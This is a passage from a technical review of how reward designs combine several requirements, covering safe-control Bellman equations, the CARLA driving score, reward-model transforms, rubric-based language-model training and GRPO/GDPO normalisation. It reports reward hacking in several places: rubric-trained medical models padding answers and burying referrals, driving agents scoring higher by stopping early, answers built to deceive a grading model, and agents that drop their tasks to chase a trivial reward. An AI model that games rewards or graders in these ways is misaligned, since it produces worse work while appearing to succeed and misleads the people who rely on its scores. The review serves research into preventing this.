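Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation to maximise the sum of rewards over a run. The equation defines the value of a state as the reward there plus the value of the best state the robot can reach next. The learner can therefore update its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next, without waiting for the run to end.

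A sum, like an average over time, lets high safety margins at some moments offset a violation at another. Suppose the margins are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6 along one route, and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 along another. The sums are 1.2 and 1.0, so training favors the first route, even though its negative margin is a violation.

Sharpless, So and colleagues, in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, train robots with Bellman equations that use minimums and maximums instead. Write q for the safety margin in the current state, r for the margin on reaching the target, and V⁺ for the value of the best next state. The equations are

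- V = min(q, V⁺), for staying safe at all times
- V = min(q, max(r, V⁺)), for staying safe until the robot reaches the target

The values along the first route, from the last state back to the first, are 0.6, −0.2 and −0.2. The violation therefore already lowers the first state's value, two steps before the end. The training version mixes in a small share of the current margins so that repeated updates converge on a single answer.

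Even when Singh and Saha use the minimum within each time window, their training method adds up the scores of successive windows, so good windows can make up for a bad one.

A robot's best score for meeting two requirements together can be lower than its best score for either one alone. Suppose a warehouse robot can reach the drop-off point with a margin of 0.7 by driving past a worker, or stay clear of everyone with a margin of 0.9 by not moving. If the only route to the drop-off point passes too close to the worker, no plan meets both requirements. But training a separate value for each requirement and taking the minimum would give 0.7, making the task look feasible.

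Sharpless and colleagues avoid this by breaking a task into stages. To visit several targets in any order, the robot first has to reach one from which it can still visit the rest. This takes 2ᴺ − 1 separate values for N targets, or 1,023 for ten. Safety limits need fewer, because any number of "always" requirements can share one value if the designer first takes the lowest margin at each moment. But the lowest margin then hides the others again.

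In simulation, the method succeeded more often than standard reinforcement learning with robustness as the reward, and it reliably handled sequences of up to 128 targets in a fixed order. A drone and a four-legged robot also used it to herd three other drones through a gap. The exact equations do not hold when an action's outcome is random, although the method can still work in practice. Sharpless and colleagues mostly used pass-or-fail scores because margins can encourage odd behaviour, such as reaching a target and then moving far away to gain a larger safety margin. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well the size of a margin guides learning.

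### A product in use: the CARLA driving score

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving software. The leaderboard's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. *LangProp* (2024) lists the factors as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

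A car that drives half the route perfectly and a car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian both score 50. *TransFuser* (2022), a study of driving software that combines camera and laser data, reports route completion and infractions per kilometre as well as the score, so readers can tell such cases apart.

The product can also give a car a higher score for stopping early. Continuing raises the score only if the extra distance outweighs the next penalty. If a car has completed 60% of its route without an infraction and would hit a pedestrian on the rest, finishing lowers its score from 60 to 50. Smaller infractions can have the same effect as they accumulate. The table shows the score of a car that runs a red light after every 20% of the route, measured just before the next red light or at the finish.

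| Route completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights run | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Driving score | 20 | 28 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 24.0 |

This car does best by stopping at 60%. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) also notes that, at a constant infraction rate, the score can fall as the car completes more of the route, especially on long routes. It uses a normalised score on those routes to avoid the problem. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), driving agents often benefited from stopping early under version 2.0 of the leaderboard, where the best score was 6.8 out of 100. Version 2.1 changed the penalty formula to favour finishing the route.

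Stopping before hitting a pedestrian is the right choice on a real street. But a car also raises its score by stopping when it is driving badly, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring version may pick one that stops instead of continuing to drive.

### From seven requirements to hundreds

Apart from the tests with many targets, these experiments used far fewer requirements than a full set of driving rules contains. In 2021, Aguilar and colleagues planned to apply their reward to driving, which has more than 200 requirements. The 2025 study reports good results for up to seven requirements and calls large numbers of conflicting requirements an open challenge. Planning software for self-driving cars has used ranked rules successfully, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this worked with only a few critical rules.

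Tests with only a few requirements leave out most of the conflicts possible in a long list. Five requirements form 10 pairs that might conflict, while 200 form 19,900. A high success rate on each requirement is also less reassuring when the list is long. If 200 independent safety limits each held in 99% of runs, only 13% of runs would meet them all.

The balance between requirements can also change with their number, even if the formula stays the same. In the HPRS example, a car halfway round the track with five comfort requirements loses as much potential by completely breaking one of them as it gains by driving about 8% of a lap. With 190 comfort requirements, it loses only as much as it gains by driving a quarter of 1% of a lap. An engineer who had checked that the car gave comfort the right weight with seven requirements would have to check again with 200.

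## Combining reward models and rubric criteria for language models

Requirement scores for a language model's answers come from other models, because the answers have no distances or speeds to measure. A reward model scores a property such as helpfulness, or a judge model evaluates the answer against each criterion in a rubric. Developers usually take a weighted sum of the results. When training goes badly, the cause may be the rule that combines the scores, the scores themselves, or a missing criterion.

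### Giving a reward model's score a zero point

Most reward models fit people's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all these probabilities unchanged. A reward of 2 can therefore mean an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. Nor is a reward of zero the boundary between answers that meet the requirements and answers that break them.

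Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, fix the zero by choosing a reference answer for each prompt. They call an answer good on a property if people would prefer it to the reference. For harmlessness, the reference can be a stock refusal. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt and used a chosen percentile of their rewards. The difference s = r − r_ref is then a requirement score with a meaningful sign, and σ(s) is the probability that the answer is good. The combined reward is

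ln σ(s₁) + ln σ(s₂) + … + ln σ(sₙ)

If the judgements are independent, the sum is the log-probability that the answer is good on every property, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product.

The reward uses a logarithm because training penalizes drifting from the initial model. With a penalty of strength 1, the ideal trained model multiplies the initial probability of each answer by e raised to its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the reward is the logarithm of a probability p, the multiplier is p. The trained model then behaves as if it sampled answers from the initial model and kept only those judged good on everything.

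Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers judged on two properties. One answer has a 0.9 chance of being good on each property, and the other has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards add up to about 4.4 for both answers, so training on the plain sum leaves their relative probability unchanged. With the transform, training multiplies their relative probabilities by 0.81 and about 0.45, which favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. The transform also keeps training from giving much weight to tiny improvements. Raising an answer's chance of being good from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its relative probability by 10 under the raw reward, but by only 1.01 under the transformed reward.

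No term can rise above zero, so a very good score can offset only a limited amount. When a score is far below the reference, its term falls almost in proportion to the score. The formula therefore resembles a smooth version of DL2, which assigns 0 to a requirement that is met and scores a violated one by the size of the violation.

It isn't a veto, however. If the warehouse scores were log-odds of this kind, run A would have a 0.16 chance of being good on all four requirements and run C only 0.08, because a margin of 0.1 is barely better than even odds. Multiplying every score by 10 would reverse the order, giving run A a chance of 0.12 and run C 0.29.

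Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. An answer won if it beat the initial model's median score on both properties, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. Training on the transformed sum produced wins more often than training on the best of nine weighted sums. The transformed sum also did better when it was used only to pick the best of several sampled answers, and when the trained model had drifted only slightly from the initial model. Both conditions leave little room to exploit errors in the reward, so the gain there probably comes from requiring both properties.

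The independence assumption is easier to satisfy with two properties than with a long rubric, where some criteria may overlap almost completely. If an answer has a 0.8 chance of meeting each of two such criteria, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.64, although the true chance of meeting both is close to 0.8.

### The utility-inspired transform

Maura-Rivero and colleagues double negative scores and take the logarithm of positive ones. Their transform draws on the economic idea that a hungry person values the first slice of bread more than the tenth. They tested it on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, transforming only the harmlessness reward. A judge model then compared the resulting model's responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the judge chose the transformed version in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

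When they removed the doubling and kept the logarithm, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness fell sharply, because the model began to avoid answering. Removing only the logarithm made little difference, so most of the benefit came from the heavier penalty on harmful answers. The baseline weighted both rewards equally, so simply increasing the weight on harmlessness might have achieved part of the gain.

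The transform needs a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable rewards. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried a few values and found that 0 worked best, but Wang and colleagues found that their own transform performed worse than no transform when it used a fixed reference of 0. Because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, a threshold that suits one reward model may not suit another.

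### Taking the worst of several reward models

An older use of the minimum protects against errors in a single reward model. Developers train several models to score the same requirement and use the lowest score, so an answer gains nothing if only some of the models overrate it. The minimum is taken over several estimates of one requirement rather than over several requirements. It doesn't protect against errors that all the models share. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that earlier work found ensembles of reward models reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it.

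### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

Besides the problem of where zero falls, a judge model's scores can differ in scale from one criterion to another. A common way to get a score is to ask the judge whether an answer meets a criterion, then subtract the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score on answers that meet it, minus the average on answers that don't. In a weighted sum, a criterion's actual influence is its weight times its gain. For one judge, Mistral-7B, the gains averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

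Shifting and rescaling each criterion's scores, the obvious repair, made the combined score less likely to put a group of answers entirely in the right order in five of the six combinations of dataset and scoring method that the researchers tested with this judge. They rescaled the scores so that answers that break a criterion average 0 and answers that meet it average 1, using true labels that a developer would not normally have. On the PointRubric dataset, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly, called exact ranking, fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. In the one combination that improved, it rose from 2.30% to 3.01%.

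Suppose criterion 1 has a gain of 20, criterion 2 has a gain of 2, and the judge's random errors are about 2 on both. Rescaling divides each criterion's errors by its gain, which leaves errors of about 0.1 on criterion 1 and about 1 on criterion 2. The errors on criterion 2 are as large as the gap between meeting and breaking it, and they now enter the sum with full weight. Before rescaling, they were small next to criterion 1's gap of 20, so they did little damage to the ranking of responses that differed on criterion 1.

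The researchers split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

difference = base signal + imbalance + error

The base signal is the average gain times the difference in the number of criteria the two answers meet, divided by the total number of criteria. The imbalance is positive when the better answer meets the high-gain criteria and negative when the worse answer does. The raw scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance was positive and 86.44% when it was negative.

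The paper's own remedy is to clip extreme scores. For each group of answers, it splits all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside these two medians to the nearer one. This raised exact ranking on PointRubric from 75.30% to 77.22%. Switching to a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised it to 84.89% without clipping, so a developer who can afford a stronger judge should probably try that first. Clipping helped more in training. A model that scored 43.32 on a writing benchmark before training reached 45.83 with raw scores and 52.24 with clipped ones, averaged over three runs.

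These experiments define the correct ranking of answers by how many criteria each one meets. An answer that omits a vital warning but meets two extra trivial criteria therefore ranks above one that includes the warning. The remedy brings the judge's scores closer to an accurate count, so trivial criteria can still compensate for a missed vital one.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for an answer to a safety-related prompt as

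reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. An answer can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

The table compares the product with an average for four answers to a risky request. The scores are invented.

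| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Detailed answer, borderline violation | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 |

The average gives half marks to dangerous instructions, while the product gives them 0. The product also gives 0 to a bare refusal, so a model gets a higher reward by finding something safe and useful to say. But a low safety score cancels the reward completely only if it is exactly 0. In the last row, extra helpfulness outweighs a borderline violation, even though the stated aim is to keep strictly within the safety policy. How often this happens depends on how low the safety model scores borderline answers.

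In a controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse unsafe requests and one with the new method. People rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the other. They also found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, an automatic grader found slightly more violations in the new model's answers to openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the violations tended to be less severe.

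This is good evidence for the method as a whole but little evidence about the effect of multiplication, because the two models also learned from different example answers. Yuan and colleagues don't report a version that adds helpfulness and safety instead of multiplying them and keeps everything else the same.

### Gating on essential criteria

A gate can enforce a limit that a graded product leaves soft. Yu and colleagues compute the reward for questions about images as

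reward = content gate × format gate × weighted sum of criterion scores

The content gate closes if an answer fails one essential criterion (a score below 0.5) or only partly meets two (a score of at least 0.5 but below 1 on each).

Before applying the gate, the method stretches each criterion's scores across the answers to the same prompt, so that small differences between answers still count. This can change which answers pass. Suppose three answers score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on an essential criterion, and the gate's threshold is 0.5. The stretched scores are 0, 0.4 and 1. The middle answer's original score would have passed, but its stretched score fails, so it gets no reward. The same answer could have passed if the other two had been weaker. Applying the gate to the original scores would keep the standard fixed.

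A gate is also only as reliable as the verdicts that control it. Yu and colleagues use a program to check a criterion whenever they can, for example by comparing a number in the answer with the correct one. They tested the scoring model on 1,000 deliberately faulty answers. It wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time when the answer never stated a final result, and 18.0% of the time when the answer was built to deceive it. Training reinforces answers that earn credit through such errors, so even a modest error rate can matter.

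Models trained with the full method averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. Models rewarded only for the final answer averaged between 76.4 and 77.4. The two methods differ in much more than the gate, so the gate's share of this gain is unknown.

### What happened when a medical model trained on a weighted sum

The most direct test of aggregation in language models is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), which keeps the criteria fixed and varies how they are combined into a reward. The main experiments train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, each with its own rubric of typically 20 to 30 criteria. A judge model checks the answers against these criteria, and training uses GRPO with eight answers per question. The researchers trained each version three times.

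The study measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practising physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training did not use the physicians' criteria.

Under a weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and answers became about four times as long. One trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in text. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early; in a repeat of the experiment, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

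| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All criteria rewritten as one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
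| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |

In the third row, the judge passes each group of original criteria only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The three training runs scored 38.8, 31.9 and 33.9, all higher than the best weighted-sum run, which scored 28.4. Asking the judge for a single score from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist recovered slightly more.

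The full method rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. A version that gave partial credit for each group scored almost the same as the strict version (36.3 against 36.8), so the evidence doesn't favour all-or-nothing rules. The rewards that performed better all avoid scoring every criterion separately and adding the results.

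The reweighting in the seventh row tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests, but it didn't help. In a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, these changes raise a critical criterion's share of the total from about 3% to about 10%, which is still far from a veto. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain its fall.

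No version trained by reinforcement learning got back to 54.1. The closest, trained with rewritten groups and a strong penalty for drifting from the initial model, reached 53.6. Its coverage was only 28.4 and its answers were almost as short as the untrained model's, so it had hardly learned anything. Without the penalty, models trained on rewritten groups still wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters. Extra material still raises the reward because high scores in one group can still offset low scores in another.

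Merging everything into one group removes this compensation but leaves little to learn from. About two thirds of the sampled groups of eight answers got identical rewards, so GRPO had no difference to reinforce in those groups. That would happen if each answer had about a 5% chance of passing, because all eight would then fail about 66% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, scored much higher on appropriateness, at 66.3. Each example came with the same dataset and was the best of six answers by rubric score. The rubrics were thus good enough to choose among a few existing answers, even though maximising their weighted sum for 300 steps did harm. However, fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a hard science test by 12 points.

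All the scores in the table come from one judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is a reasonable stand-in, though it did worse on complex answers. With a second judge, from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points instead of 28.1. With a third, GPT-5.6-luna, it fell from 33.7 to 14.4. GPT-5.6-luna also scored both the grouped and the whole-list versions above the weighted sum. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

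Results differed in other subjects. On four general criteria, such as answering the main request first, training on a weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them or scoring the whole list recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting the groups recovered 7.5. The science rubrics also had fewer criteria and used penalties, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's design.

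### The rival explanation: failures that no criterion names

In May, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar decline in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with a weighted sum, and looked for two causes: judges that misapply the rubric and rubrics that omit important failures.

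To measure judging errors, they took the criteria for which an answer had newly gained credit since the last checkpoint and counted how often three stronger models all rejected that credit. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem by planting known biases in a judge and observing when training begins to exploit them.

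The most common error, about a third of the false credits, was accepting an answer that had only one of the two things a criterion required. A judge faces the same kind of task when it has to decide whether an answer meets a whole group of criteria. A developer could instead collect a separate verdict on each criterion and multiply them in code, but then the judge's wrongful failures accumulate. If the judge wrongly fails each met criterion 5% of the time, independently, an answer that meets all ten criteria in a group fails the group about 40% of the time.

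The decline persisted with the stronger judge. On the medical task, models grading with the rubric chose the trained model's answers over the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward adding material and seldom penalise bad material. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per setting. They did not test whether changing the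 rubric or the aggregation rule would stop the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed both, and its results support both explanations. The grouped and whole-list versions show that aggregation matters even when the wording stays the same. The researchers also added a criterion to the plain weighted sum: the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. Adding the same criterion to the rewritten groups raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1, so the two changes help in partly different ways.

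Adding the new criterion tested the rival explanation on favourable terms, because the criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight and required nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. A developer who didn't already know what was missing would probably gain less from adding a criterion. However, no grouping rule can penalise a failure that none of the criteria cover. The failure clauses partly fill this gap, and removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

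Two later methods largely keep the existing rule for combining criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, which could supply missing criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes randomly selected criteria at each training step, so that a model can't keep optimising against the same list. If the criteria have equal weights and each selection has the same size, an answer's average reward over many selections equals its reward on the full rubric. Dropout may make particular flaws harder to exploit, but on average, passing an easy criterion can still make up for failing a vital one.

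## How normalisation during training merges the scores again

GRPO can merge scores that the aggregation rule kept distinct, because it rescales each answer's combined reward against the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt before using it.

### From rewards to advantages

GRPO turns the total rewards of a group of answers (typically 4 to 32 answers) into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the overall level and scale of the totals. The table shows both steps for the smallest case from Liu and colleagues, in which two answers can each earn two pass-or-fail rewards.

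| Totals | After subtracting the mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, 1 | 1.41 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

When a group has only two answers, the advantages show only which one has the higher total. Larger groups preserve the relative gaps between totals, but totals of 0, 1 and 2 still give the same advantages as totals of 0, 2 and 4.

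### How spread becomes a weight

Dividing by the standard deviation of the total also determines how much each requirement counts. Write rₖ for an answer's score on requirement k, mₖ for the group's mean score on it and σₖ for the group's standard deviation, or spread. The normalised score is zₖ = (rₖ − mₖ)/σₖ. If σ is the spread of the totals, the answer's advantage is

Σ (rₖ − mₖ)/σ = Σ (σₖ/σ) · zₖ

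Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *AeSlides*, where they train a model to lay out presentation slides. GRPO in effect weights each normalised score by σₖ/σ, whether or not the designer intended it. In their simulations with four rewards, one reward dominated the advantage once its spread was about three times that of the others.

For a pass-or-fail requirement, the spread depends on how many answers break it. In a group of eight answers, the spread is 0.53 if four break the requirement and 0.35 if only one does. A rarely broken requirement therefore gets a low weight, especially when combined with a reward on a wider scale.

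Suppose four answers get a quality score of 3 and four get 1, and one of the high-quality answers breaks a rule. Each answer that keeps the rule gets one extra point. The rule-breaking answer then has a total of 3, the other three good answers have 4, and the four weak answers have 2. The mean is 2.875, so the rule-breaking answer gets an advantage of about +0.13, and training makes it slightly more likely.

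When every answer in a group breaks a requirement, each score for it equals the mean, so the requirement adds zero to every advantage and gives no signal. If a policy meets a requirement in only 1% of its answers, all the answers will break it in 92% of groups of eight. The policy then gets almost no feedback on the requirement it is worst at, and rescaling the scores can't help.

Coarse scoring causes the same problem. When Pan and colleagues used a model to grade the slides, all the rewards were identical in about 30% of groups. The figure was 0.14% when programs measured the layout and the training code normalised each measurement separately. Most of that difference probably comes from the finer measurements.

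### Normalising each reward before adding

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA in January 2026, changes the order of the steps. It normalises each reward within the group and then adds the normalised scores:

advantage = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

The weights w are now the ones the designer chose. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed normalising rewards by their variance so that each contributes equally.

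In the two-answer case, GDPO gives advantages of ±1.41 when one answer meets both requirements and the other meets neither, and ±0.71 when they differ on only one. GDPO also reverses the result for the eight answers. The rule-breaking answer's normalised quality score is 0.94, and its normalised rule score is (0 − 0.875)/0.354, or about −2.5. Its advantage before the batch step is therefore −1.54, so training makes the answer less likely.

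When only one answer in a group of n breaks a pass-or-fail rule, its normalised score is −(n − 1)/√n, whatever the rule is about. This is about −2.5 for eight answers and −3.75 for sixteen. A missing full stop and a dangerous instruction therefore get the same score unless the designer gives the two rules different weights.

The large negative score applies to one answer, and the other seven get only +0.35, so the rule doesn't necessarily outweigh everything else. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for a single pass-or-fail reward, GRPO's update is proportional to the spread. Other things being equal, a rule that one answer in eight breaks therefore produces an update about 66% as large as that of a rule that half the answers break. Without dividing by the spread, the update is proportional to the squared spread, and the figure is 44%.

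### What GDPO still merges

GDPO still adds the normalised scores into one number, so opposite scores can cancel. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers whose scores each total 1, and state that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages. With equal weights, however, the advantages work out to zero.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
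| Reward 1, normalised | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.15 |
| Reward 2, normalised | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reward's normalised scores are non-zero, but the scores for each answer add up to zero. This always happens when two pass-or-fail rewards have the same total in every answer, because any rise in one reward is then matched by an equal fall in the other. Unequal weights leave a small remainder. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model to judge the safety of AI agents, weights its three rewards 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. It also keeps every group in which at least one of the three rewards varies.

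With three or more rewards, GDPO can give answers different advantages even when their totals are equal. Suppose two of four answers meet only requirement 1, a third meets only requirement 2 and the fourth meets only requirement 3. GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero. GDPO gives the first two −0.13 and the others +0.13, so it favours answers that meet a requirement few others meet.

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, measure this kind of merging with a collapse ratio, the share of answer pairs in a group whose advantages are almost equal. They used rewards for accuracy and speed to train a language model that generates several tokens at once. Normalising the two rewards separately substantially lowered the ratio. A low ratio doesn't show that the distinctions are useful, because adding a random number to each advantage would also bring it close to zero.

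### Results with GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and programming. The tool-calling models received a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and another of 0 or 1 for correct format. The mathematics models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows percentages, and its mathematics results are from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, only.

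| Model and measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B: accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Tool calling, 1.5B: correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calling, 3B: accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Tool calling, 3B: correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
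| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B: accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B: too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five training runs. Training with either method lowered the models' accuracy on AIME, probably because they learned to write much shorter answers, but GDPO lowered it less. Across all three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO produced higher accuracy than GRPO in ten comparisons, lower accuracy in four and the same accuracy in one.

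In programming, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on two rewards passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more test cases with GDPO, depending on the benchmark. When a third reward, for bug-free code, was added, the pass rates were about equal, but the GDPO model wrote fewer overlong answers and fewer buggy programs on all four benchmarks. On Taco problems, for example, overlong answers fell from 14.7% to 10.6% and buggy programs from 30.0% to 28.0%.

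Pan and colleagues also found that separate normalisation helped modestly, raising the share of slides with the right proportions from 75% to 85% and the average human rating from 3.44 to 3.56. Elements overlapped less, but whitespace and visual balance got very slightly worse.

Other comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained programming models of four sizes on seven rewards. Average pass rates with GRPO and GDPO differed by at most 0.2 points at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest.

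Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *DVAO* that GDPO made a model worse at mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base answered 25.8% of problems correctly before training, 39.0% after training on summed rewards and only 13.4% after GDPO, although 97.8% of its answers then stayed within the length limit. The same thing happened with an 8-billion-parameter model. But a version that normalised each reward separately and left out the batch step reached 38.8%. Separate normalisation alone therefore can't explain the failure, which points to the batch step or to how it was implemented. Liu and colleagues, however, found that training sometimes failed without the batch step.

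*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four failed attempts to normalise five rewards separately for a search agent, using a custom method rather than NVIDIA's. Verma blames correlations between the rewards, but the evidence is weak because one version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory. Positive correlation also shouldn't make rewards cancel, because rewards that rise together reinforce each other when added. Search cost is a more likely source of conflict because it rises as answers improve.

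### Small differences made large

Dividing by a small spread enlarges all remaining differences, including accidental ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's gradient estimate has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. If the variance falls to a hundredth of its original value and the noise stays the same, the bound rises a hundredfold.

The proof concerns one combined reward, but normalising each criterion separately can make the problem worse. Suppose a judge model scores answers on 15 criteria, and the answers really differ on only one. On the other 14, the judge's scores vary at random by about 0.01. In a plain sum, this noise is negligible next to a real difference of 0.5. GDPO rescales all 15 sets of scores to the same spread, so the combined noise from the other 14 becomes about √14, or 3.7, times as large as the signal.

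A trivial reward can grow in the same way. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents to do household tasks in a text simulator. The agents earned 10 points for success, plus a reward for getting better at predicting what they would observe next. This second reward could change the total for an attempt by at most 0.1.

When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward was often the main remaining difference. Write λ for its coefficient, s for an attempt's prediction score, m for the group's mean prediction score and σₛ for the spread. The advantage is then

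λ(s − m)/(λσₛ) = (s − m)/σₛ

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the prediction reward's coefficient, so making the reward smaller doesn't reduce its effect. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and final success rates were 1% or lower with all three. In the runs that collapsed on these tasks, the agents learned to predict their observations almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward. The attempts also incurred small penalties for invalid actions, but agents with only those penalties didn't collapse.

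When Liu and colleagues also tried removing the division in their tool-calling experiment, the share of answers in the correct format fell to 0%, though accuracy was 29.3%, close to GRPO's 30.2%. A likely reason is that correctness scores could differ by up to 6 points and format scores by only 1. In groups where the answers differed only in format, GRPO's division had enlarged that difference enough for the model to learn from it. A small spread in scores doesn't show whether a requirement is neglected or trivial, so the division enlarges the differences in both cases.

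### Adjusting the weights during training

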